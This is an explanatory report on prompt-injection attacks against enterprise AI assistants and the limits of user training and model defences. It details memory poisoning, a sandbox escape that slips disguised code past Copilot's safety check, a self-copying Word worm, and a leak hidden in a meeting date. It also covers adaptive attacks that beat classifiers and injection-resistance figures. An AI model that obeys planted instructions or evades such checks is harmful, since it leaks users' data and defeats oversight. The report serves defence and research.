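Accounts differ on which product was vulnerable. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* refers only to Microsoft Copilot, and gives the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists both Copilot Personal and 365 Copilot as affected by CoSnitch. Varonis, which discovered the flaw, names only Copilot Personal, and its attack used that consumer product's web address. Varonis's account is the better evidence, so CoSnitch should not count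 as another break of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis caused some of the confusion itself by repeatedly warning about enterprise data in its report.

The flaw still matters to employers whose staff connect a personal assistant to accounts that contain work material. Rehberger had shown that the memory problem extended beyond the consumer product. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, so the fix took about eight months. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

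The usual response to a compromised account is to change the password, end all active sessions and perhaps set the laptop up again. Varonis points out that a false memory survives all of this, because it is stored with the user's Copilot profile. Someone has to delete it in the memory settings.

Defenders may have little other evidence to work with. In Rehberger's tests, a small line reading "Memory updated" appeared below the user's message. He quotes Microsoft's documentation, as of 13 April 2026, as saying that memory actions created no entries in Purview, the company's compliance and audit product. By June, Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) said that customers could search for and remove AI-related data with eDiscovery, its tool for finding records in legal and internal investigations. This could help an investigator find a false memory, but it might not reveal which document or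 web page had planted it.

Microsoft has also published queries that search email, Teams messages and clicked links for prefilled prompts containing words such as "remember". The queries would catch the promotional buttons but miss an instruction hidden in a document or on a web page.

### When the assistant can act

A person can notice a wrong answer before acting on it, but a tool that edits, sends or runs something can remove that chance. In another of Måløy's attacks on Outlook, Copilot inserted internal material into a draft reply to the attacker. An employee who sent the draft without reading it closely would have emailed the company's data to the attacker from a genuine account.

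Requiring approval for every outgoing message helps, but vendors tend to make exceptions for actions that look harmless. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a Microsoft agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could leak data through an image request, and that data could include OneDrive download links that work without a further login. The approval rule was based on the recipient and did not account for what the mail program would do when displaying the message. Blocking outside images in these messages would have closed this channel.

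Rubrik, a data security company, went further and gained continuing control of an assistant. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that begins when an employee uploads a Word document containing hidden instructions. Copilot follows them and runs the attacker's code in its code interpreter. Copilot normally refuses to run suspicious code, but its safety check relied on how the code looked, so the attacker got past it by disguising the code.

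The code still had to get out of the sandbox. A file with the wrong permissions gave it full control inside, and from there it could reach an internal Azure service that did not check who was making a request. Through that service, the code took over the node, the machine running the sandbox. Microsoft had cut the sandbox off from the internet, but the node had a connection. Microsoft could have stopped the attack at this stage by requiring authentication for the service or by limiting the node's outgoing traffic to the addresses it needed.

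At first, Lahav could steal only the documents that passed through the sandbox. He then realised that the connection could also carry requests back into the victim's conversation. The attacker could ask Copilot a question, read the full answer and decide what to ask next, all with the victim's access to mail, files, calendar and chats. An attacker using ChatMate who found a mention of a merger could go on to ask for the contract, whereas an attacker using EchoLeak had to specify in advance, in one planted email, what to look for.

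Rubrik calls this remote prompt execution and describes ChatMate as the first documented case. Lahav concedes that Reprompt, Varonis's earlier attack on the consumer Copilot, used a closely related loop, in which a server chose each new instruction based on the previous answer. ChatMate was new in letting a person hold an open-ended conversation with the victim's assistant after breaking out of a sandbox.

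Lahav's own account suggests that the attack wasn't easy to develop. It took five separate flaws, and he got stuck and put the project aside for about a month. Fiehler (2026) nevertheless calls the attack relatively easy in *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's announcement of the research. Attackers who bought a finished version would have an easier time than Lahav did. He couldn't reach other customers' data from the node, and Copilot limits the number of turns in a conversation, which would eventually have cut the attacker off. Microsoft had fixed the flaws before he recorded his demonstration, so the video simulates the internet connection to the attacker.

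Rubrik reported the flaws on 10 February 2026, and Microsoft had fixed the whole chain by mid-April. Microsoft assigned the escape CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8, and paid a $48,000 bounty. Lahav presented the work at the Black Hat USA conference in August. One of the ReLeak chains later broke the same interpreter's isolation again.

ChatMate demonstrated damage to confidentiality, but integrity would also be at risk wherever the assistant could edit or send without a separate approval. The victim would have seen very little, because the hidden instructions told Copilot not to mention the code. As with ReLeak's saved files, nothing would have appeared in the company's network logs. A defender might find the uploaded document and, if the audit log includes Copilot's searches, a run of unrelated searches in the same conversation. If an employee uploads a form and then appears to search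 for passwords, board minutes and personal meetings, the conversation is worth investigating.

### When one assistant's output becomes another's input

Organisations often write new documents from old ones, and Måløy used this habit to make his Word attack spread. His hidden instructions told Copilot to halve the figures and to copy the instructions themselves into the new report. If a colleague then used that report to draft another document, Copilot could follow the instructions again and copy them into that document too.

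IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes an earlier worm, Morris II, developed by researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit. Its prompt made a model reproduce the prompt in its output, and the worm spread between email assistants in a controlled setting. The researchers tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. Måløy's version worked in Word, where people already pass documents around.

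TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* points out that the Word attack needs no macro, the small program inside a document that older Word viruses relied on. A scanner looking for malicious code would find only text. The attacker makes the planted text white and very small, but Copilot ignores formatting, so the model receives the hidden sentences along with everything else. The victim doesn't have to choose the infected file, since Copilot may find it while searching OneDrive for relevant material.

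The worm spreads only when somebody uses an infected document in another Copilot task, so it is slower than a conventional network worm, which can copy itself to thousands of machines without any human action. It may stop spreading if people rewrite the text or use a different program. How far it would spread in a real company is unknown.

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A new editing feature in April blocked his original wording, but a reworded version worked. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model, and he got past that change by the next day. When Måløy published the attack, 144 days after reporting it, Willison (2026) noted in *AI Worming through Word* that no available mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

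*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes a proposed defence against planted content spreading between AI agents. Text that a model has written is tagged so that the next agent won't treat it as an instruction. Agents that exchange messages directly could keep the tag attached, but in an office it would have to survive employees editing the assistant's draft, pasting parts of it into an email and saving it as a PDF.

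The spread is mainly a failure of integrity, but a copied instruction could also direct each new assistant to look for data. Each employee who used the document would then expose a different set of files. Defenders can search for the hidden text. White text in a tiny font has few innocent uses, and the same hidden sentences in reports by several authors would be strong evidence of a worm. A search for the original file name would miss these reports, and Måløy found that the infection continued even after the original was gone.

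## Why is training users not enough?

Most large organisations train employees to recognise phishing, the deceptive messages that trick people into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or approving something they shouldn't. Extending that training to attacks on assistants would help only where an employee's behaviour decides whether the attack succeeds, because training changes only what people do.

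### Four conditions for training to work

A trained employee can stop an attack if four conditions hold. She needs a cue, meaning a visible sign that something may be wrong, and a moment of decision, when the attack cannot continue until she acts. She must also be able to tell a safe choice from an unsafe one, and the safe choice must prevent the harm.

| | Zero-click attack | One-click attack | Request for approval |
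|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cue | None before the leak | A link, possibly to a genuine address | The request itself |
| Moment of decision | None, apart from asking an ordinary question | Whether to click | Whether to approve |
| Telling safe from unsafe | Not possible from what she sees | Sometimes | Depends on what the request shows |
| Power to stop the harm | None | Only before the click | Yes, if the action really waits for her |

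EchoLeak met none of the conditions for training to work. The employee didn't have to open the planted email, and any broken image in the answer would have appeared too late to warn her. She could have protected herself only by not asking Copilot about her work, and no company that pays for Copilot will train its employees to do that.

SearchLeak needed the employee to click a link, so they had a chance to avoid the attack, but such a link is hard to recognise as malicious. According to iTnews, the link in Reprompt, a similar attack on the consumer version of Copilot, led to Microsoft's own chatbot. Someone who checked the address before clicking, as security courses advise, would have found nothing wrong. Reprompt could also continue after the user closed the Copilot tab, so noticing something odd a few seconds later might not have been enough to stop it.

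A request for approval comes closest to meeting all four conditions, because the software shows the employee a question and waits for her answer. Whether she can answer correctly depends on how much information the request includes and how many other requests she has seen that day.

### What ordinary phishing training achieves

Some of the best evidence comes from UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial in which 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Employees in four of the five groups saw a training page whenever they clicked the link in an email. The page was either static or interactive, and either general or tailored to the email they had fallen for. The control group saw an ordinary error page.

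The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Training lowered the odds of failing by an estimated 9.5% (95% confidence interval: 5.0% to 13.7%), after adjustment for differences between the emails and for earlier failures. Training helped, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

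Every employee also had to take an annual security course. The researchers found no significant relationship between how recently someone had completed it and how likely they were to click. This result only compares recent training with older training, so the course may still have some lasting benefit over no course at all.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later failing than those who had not, though careful people may be more likely to finish. Forcing everyone to finish might not help, because among employees who received static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

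In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who were offered voluntary training after falling for a phishing email became more likely to fall for later ones, possibly because the training page gave them a false sense of security.

The results of the later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), were more favourable to training. In that study, 4,554 employees in nine groups received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Among the people who entered login details on a fake site at least once, 0.7% of those given only training did so for all three emails, compared with 7.9% of those given no intervention. This large difference comes from very few people, about one in the training group and ten in the other.

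Another group received no training page after a failure but got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean mandatory training. They entered login details about as rarely as the trained group and clicked on fewer links. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder and that the training's content adds little. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting the emails made no measurable difference. The control group in San Diego saw only an error page and so got no reminder, so reminders may also account for some of the 1.7 points there.

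*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result, based on the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 phishing campaigns. Employees who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for these, the researchers estimate that a click followed by the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Training pages could largely remove this effect if they clearly told people how to report a suspicious email or explained the emotions and mental shortcuts involved. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the estimate combines the effects of the click and the training and cannot show that training alone did harm.

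Other studies are more positive. Ho and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which training clearly helped, but the participants were volunteers, who in one case spent 15 minutes on the material. In some workplace studies, failure rates fell over time, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so the later emails may just have been easier to spot. A statistical analysis of 19,000 employees at another company also concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive emails, though the company did not assign the training at random. According to Lain and colleagues, large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are inconclusive on whether gains in knowledge help.

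The randomised trials deserve more weight, and the San Diego trial suggests that training has a small benefit. That benefit may justify a cheap reminder, but it is a weak basis for assuming employees will stop an attack.

### What carries over to assistants

A one-click attack on an assistant starts like ordinary phishing, so these results apply to it fairly directly. Suppose an attacker sends a link to 1,000 employees and 100 would click without training. If training lowers the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, 83 still click. In an attack like SearchLeak, one click is enough for the attacker to search the mail and files that the employee who clicked can open.

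Lain and colleagues also found that people fall for phishing mostly because they are inattentive, and much less because they don't know what to look for. This is a problem with assistants because employees use them to save attention, for example by asking for a summary of forty emails instead of reading them.

In the 2021 study, a warning displayed above a suspicious email did work, and a short warning worked about as well as one that listed the reasons for suspicion. But a warning helps only if the employee opens the email, which a zero-click attack doesn't require.

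The phishing studies counted clicks, logins and reports, so they can't be used to estimate how much training helps against zero-click attacks. EchoLeak is a zero-click attack, and a security team that lists only "user training" as a control against it has no effective control.

### A leak that looks like a meeting date

Employees can also review the assistant's drafts before sending them, which gives them a chance to catch leaks. But *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes an attack that would defeat even a careful reviewer. Its example involves an employee called Alice, whose assistant can search her mailbox, and an outsider called Bob, who can only send her email.

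Bob emails Alice to ask for a meeting date. He hides an instruction in the email, for example in white text, telling Alice's assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. It searches her mailbox using both her request and Bob's email, and finds that Project X's revenue is $7 million. The draft suggests meeting on "7th May". Alice reads it, sees nothing wrong and sends it, and Bob now knows the revenue.

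The whole leak is on Alice's screen, but nothing alerts her to it. The date has a second meaning only for someone who knows Bob's instruction, which she has never seen, so reading the draft more slowly would not help. She might ask why the assistant picked the 7th, but few people question a date when they are free that day.

Software that checks outgoing messages for confidential material would have the same problem, because the reply contains no revenue figure, currency sign or project name. Human review helps against leaks that are easier to spot, such as the internal material that Måløy's attack put into an Outlook draft, but the attacker can choose a leak that is harder to spot.

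The day of the month can stand for at most 31 values, so Bob could not steal a contract this way. He could still learn a price range, the number of planned redundancies or whether a merger is going ahead, and he could send another email to ask something else. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often a real assistant would follow the instruction.

Bhatt and colleagues propose checking whether every recipient may read a document before the model receives it. If Bob may not read it, the assistant would either leave the document out or ask Alice for her explicit consent to use it. Without that request, Alice cannot tell that "7th May" is a leak. The request would tell her that the reply is based on the Project X revenue file, so she could decide whether Bob should receive it.

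### Approving without reading

Any control that requires consent depends on people reading the request. Claude Code is an AI coding assistant that can run commands on a programmer's computer, and by default it used to ask for approval first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue": people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

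*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

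Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in human review doing badly. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and may have been less careful than an employee would be with her company's data. An office assistant that asks only before sending an email will also produce far fewer prompts than a coding tool. But the command in the experiment was obviously dangerous, and a real attacker would try to make a dangerous command look routine.

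Claude Code's users were much more critical when it showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of these rejections must have been about the plan's quality rather than its safety. Still, the contrast suggests that people consider a question more carefully when it is rare and about something they understand. An office assistant would therefore ask once before sending company data outside the organisation, showing the recipient and the source documents, and would not ask before every search.

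People may also overestimate how carefully they supervise an assistant. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied the everyday AI use of 12 people through interviews or observation, and found that they were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

The researchers then ran a controlled study in which 36 people programmed with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes flawed in ways that did not show. A successful attack would usually look like the last of these. If people don't notice their own lapses, a company will learn very little from surveying staff about how carefully they check the assistant's work.

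Neither study tested whether office workers notice instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. Anthropic's experiment comes closer, because a planted instruction could produce the same kind of dangerous request.

### What training can still do

Training is more useful where an employee has a decision to make. Many people don't know that a link can open an assistant and give it an instruction, and a short explanation can fix that. iTnews reports that Varonis advises users to be careful with links that open AI tools, and to read any prompt that a link has filled in. Reading the prompt helps only if the assistant waits for the user to submit it, which Copilot did not do in Reprompt or SearchLeak. Employees should also know to report clicking such a link, even if they closed the page immediately.

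Requests to let an outside agent into the company are an even better subject for training. They build on consent phishing, an older trick that Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) describes. The attacker emails a link that asks the victim to give an outside application access through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use an account without knowing its password. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) showed that an attacker could deliver such a request through the login button of an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

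In November 2026, the security company Proofpoint described a version aimed at AI agents and named it BluePhishing. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity in a company's systems, and companies create these identities from templates called blueprints. TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* explains that the attacker makes a blueprint in their own Microsoft environment and sends the victim a link to approve it. The link opens a genuine Microsoft page. Once the victim approves, the attacker can create up to 250 agent identities inside the company and use them to reach any data the approved permissions cover.

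IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* makes clear that Proofpoint presented a proof of concept, not a campaign it had observed, although TechRadar's headline suggests that criminals are already using the technique. The Italian report adds that some of the permissions the new agents inherited did not appear in Microsoft's administration portal. An administrator who checked the portal afterwards could underestimate what the agents could do.

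BluePhishing meets most of the conditions for training to work. The victim sees a request, the attack can't proceed until she answers, and refusing stops it. The page is real, so she can't detect the attack by looking for a fake one, but she can follow a simple rule of refusing any agent she did not ask for and sending the request to the IT department.

Proofpoint recommends both raising awareness and restricting which agents users may approve. The restriction is more reliable, since it still works when someone is distracted. But employees have to wait for an administrator to approve legitimate agents. It also concentrates the risk on administrators, who need the training most because their approval can give an agent access to the whole organisation's data.

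Good habits can also limit what an attacker finds. An employee who shares a salary list with three named colleagues rather than the whole company keeps it out of everyone else's search results. If she labels it as confidential, other software can apply stricter rules to it. Both habits help even against a zero-click attack, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the attack. They do little about files that people shared too widely years ago and have since forgotten.

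Reporting may be the most valuable thing to teach, because it works even if most people don't do it. In a 2021 study, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Over 15 months, the employees reported thousands of emails from hundreds of new, real phishing campaigns. The speed of the reports suggested that a company could detect a new campaign within minutes, and handling them took a reasonable amount of work.

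In the university records that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported only 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, an email sent to 1,000 people would still produce 56 reports, and the security team needs only one. A quick report could even stop a zero-click attack if the team removes the planted email from every mailbox before the assistant retrieves it. Reporting is much less likely to work when the attacker sends a single ordinary-looking email to a finance director.

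Employees can also report odd behaviour by the assistant, such as an answer that cites an unfamiliar outside email, a notice that it has saved a memory they did not ask for, or a draft to a stranger that contains internal figures. If data has already leaked, investigators at least know from the report which conversation to look at first.

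## Can the assistant be made to ignore planted instructions?

Developers can make an assistant follow planted instructions much less often, but nobody has shown how to make it ignore all of them. Whether the remaining failure rate is acceptable depends on how many times an attacker can try and what the assistant can access.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language programs use to give commands to a database. If a badly written web form pastes a visitor's name straight into a command, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can read or change the whole database. The attack is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

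Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database can then treat that text only as a name, whatever it contains.

An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because both reach it as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put markers around a retrieved email, and a model can learn to treat the marked text differently, but the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the distinction.

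David C therefore calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it encourages engineers to wait for an equivalent fix that may never come. He advises buyers to be wary of any product marketed as able to "stop" prompt injection, and says that a system may not be a good use for an LLM if the remaining risk is unacceptable. His argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. It also doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, which has to be tested.

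### Three ways to make the model harder to fool

The first defence is an injection classifier, such as the XPIA classifier that EchoLeak got past. It is usually a small model that developers train on harmless text and known attacks. If it scores an email above a threshold, the product withholds the email or refuses the request. Classifiers are popular because a company can add one without changing the main model.

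Another approach, which Microsoft calls spotlighting, is for the software to mark untrusted text, such as a retrieved email. The standing instructions tell the model to treat marked text only as information. This takes little effort and no training, but it works only if the model obeys the instruction about the marks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened standing instructions and a classifier named Prompt Shields.

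Developers can also train the main model to rank instructions by source. Typically, the vendor's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from emails or web pages comes last. Developers give the model many examples where these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its models, so that the company could fix them before release.

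All three are probabilistic defences. They teach or encourage the model to make a distinction that nothing in its design enforces.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker whose email fails can rewrite it and try again.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated text, tried it against the defence, scored the result, and used the score to write a better version. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

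Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop users from extracting harmful content. The other ten targeted prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Succeeded in every case tested |
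| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a hidden test task | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. A company that relied on those numbers would have thought it was nearly safe.

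The human competitors together succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Many of the winning texts looked like ordinary office rules, so a classifier can't block them without also blocking a lot of real rules.

These attackers were strong because they had plenty of computing power and, in the classifier tests, could see the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider who emails a finance director gets no feedback, but could subscribe to the same assistant, practise on their own account, and send only the finished attack.

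The experiment shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but it does not measure how much work that takes. The tests also differed too much to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks.

### When the planted text looks like a normal request

The defences so far treat an attack as an instruction hidden in data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that this is often the wrong thing to look for. It gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The same wording is harmless if the approval is real and an attack if it isn't. The paper says that a design like Google's CaMeL, which cuts the assistant's actions off from all outside text, would also make it ignore genuine approvals.

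The argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be passed on. An attacker only has to make one false claim about these circumstances that would make the action acceptable if it were true.

They then give a short proof that some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a genuine refund request and a forged one look identical to the assistant. It must then pay each with the same probability, *q*, so it pays the forged request with probability *q* and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *q*. These two error rates add up to 1, so the assistant can lower one only by raising the other.

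The assistant can avoid this trade-off by getting more evidence, such as asking the department head or checking a signed record. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist. The proof supports the conclusion that an assistant acting on claims it cannot check will sometimes be wrong, which is narrower than the paper's title.

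One experiment used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant had authority to act, and the other made no such claim. Two of Meta's classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, a measure of how often a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. Guessing would score 0.5. The test was hard because the classifiers saw only the email and not what the user had authorised, but a classifier that screens incoming mail by itself has the same problem.

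Training a model to resist prompt injection sometimes made matters worse. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B model sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. SecAlign, a version of the same model with this training, did so for 88.2%. On a separate set of cruder attacks, neither model sent anything, but the trained version reported only 54.6% of the attacks, compared with 89.8% for the original. These results come from one training method on one open model, so they do not show that such training generally backfires.

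The most worrying result came from an adaptive attack on an email assistant that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. The attacker was another AI model, which had seen the assistant's standing instructions and could make up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The attacker's most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best of its emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models between 63.3% and 92.6% of the time.

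Sending an unauthorised email is less serious than sending out the company's budget, and a model might be more likely to treat the second request as suspicious. Ordinary software could also catch the forged message, since the mail system has a record of what the user sent.

A clear rule from the user can help too. In a test with no attacker, a colleague's message combined an authorised task with a request to contact someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrongly contacted the outsider in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% and 0%.

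### How well newer models resist

The newest models are much better at resisting planted instructions than those of a year ago. Some of the most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. A system card is a document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

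| Test | Did the attacker adapt? | Attempts allowed | Success without extra safeguards | Success with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | No, a fixed set of 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% | Not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark | No, the same set | 15 | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Coding | Yes, but against earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
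| Operating a computer | Yes | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | Yes, according to Anthropic; professional testers wrote the attacks | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 129 |

In the coding and computer tests, the extra safeguard was a set of probes that check incoming text before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both the probes and the classifier.

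This is real progress, since Opus 4.8, released only two months earlier, failed on 7.03% of the coding attempts and 31.5% of the browser attempts without safeguards. But the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* goes further than the evidence. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what users will meet, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The same article notes that OpenAI admitted last December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

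Other companies' models did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison and has an interest in the result, but the security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers.

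An organisation-wide assistant is harder to protect than a chatbot, as OpenAI's own figures show. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-6 Sol in October, with failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. These averages don't show how many scenarios a persistent attacker would eventually break. They also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 in November.

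Buyers can't easily compare vendors' figures. VentureBeat found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta report their safety tests in different documents and different ways. Independent testing may make comparison easier. In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan says it funds the tracker itself and controls what it publishes, although it also does private testing for AI companies.

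Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick a model all failed. He accepts that training now makes these attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't use a model where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

None of these tests measured Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini Enterprise as customers use them, with all their search, display and file features. Cato's researchers reported three working attacks on Copilot between late July and August 2026, just after Anthropic published its figures for Opus 5. When Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot in Word that July, Måløy got his worm past it within a day.

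### Why a low rate may not be low enough

Suppose a planted email succeeds 0.5% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that 500 of them all fail is 0.995^500, or about 8%, so an attacker who sends 500 such emails has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

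| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

If the success rate falls to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a large improvement if every attempt is expensive, but emails cost almost nothing, and an attacker could send 500 to one employee or one to each of 500 employees.

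The success rate in this formula has to cover the whole attack, including retrieval. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model would always see the planted text, but a real assistant may never retrieve a planted email. If it retrieves only one in ten, the success rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once with 500 emails falls from 92% to 22%.

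### Correlation between attempts

Real attempts are not independent. If an email fails, a slightly reworded version sent to the same person will probably fail for the same reason.

An attacker's chance of success rises with repeated attempts, but more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that older model's failure rate as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. In the coding test of Opus 5, a success rate of 0.56% over 200 independent attempts would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke only 13. The successes were concentrated in the scenarios where the model was weakest.

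Correlation is less reassuring when an attacker sends the same email to many people who use the same assistant. In the extreme case, the email works either on all 500 employees or on none. The chance of at least one success falls from 92% to 0.5%, but a success exposes all 500 mailboxes. The average number of successes stays at 2.5.

Attackers who learn from their failures raise the success rate again. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, whereas 45 independent attempts at the original success rate of 0.67% would have succeeded in about 26%. Most of the difference came from better writing rather than persistence, since the adaptive attacker's first email already worked 61.4% of the time.

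### Detection and patching

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice. Suppose the security team spots 5% of failed attempts and permanently shuts the attacker out the first time it does. On each attempt, the attacker is then about ten times as likely to be caught as to succeed, so the overall chance of success is about 9%, even with unlimited attempts. If the team spots 1% of failures, the chance rises to about 33%. The formula is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *d* is the share of failed attempts that the team spots.

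David C recommends logging enough to make this possible, including the model's inputs and outputs and any failed attempts to use a tool. But an attacker who is blocked can come back with a new email address, and one who practised on their own account may need very few attempts against the real target.

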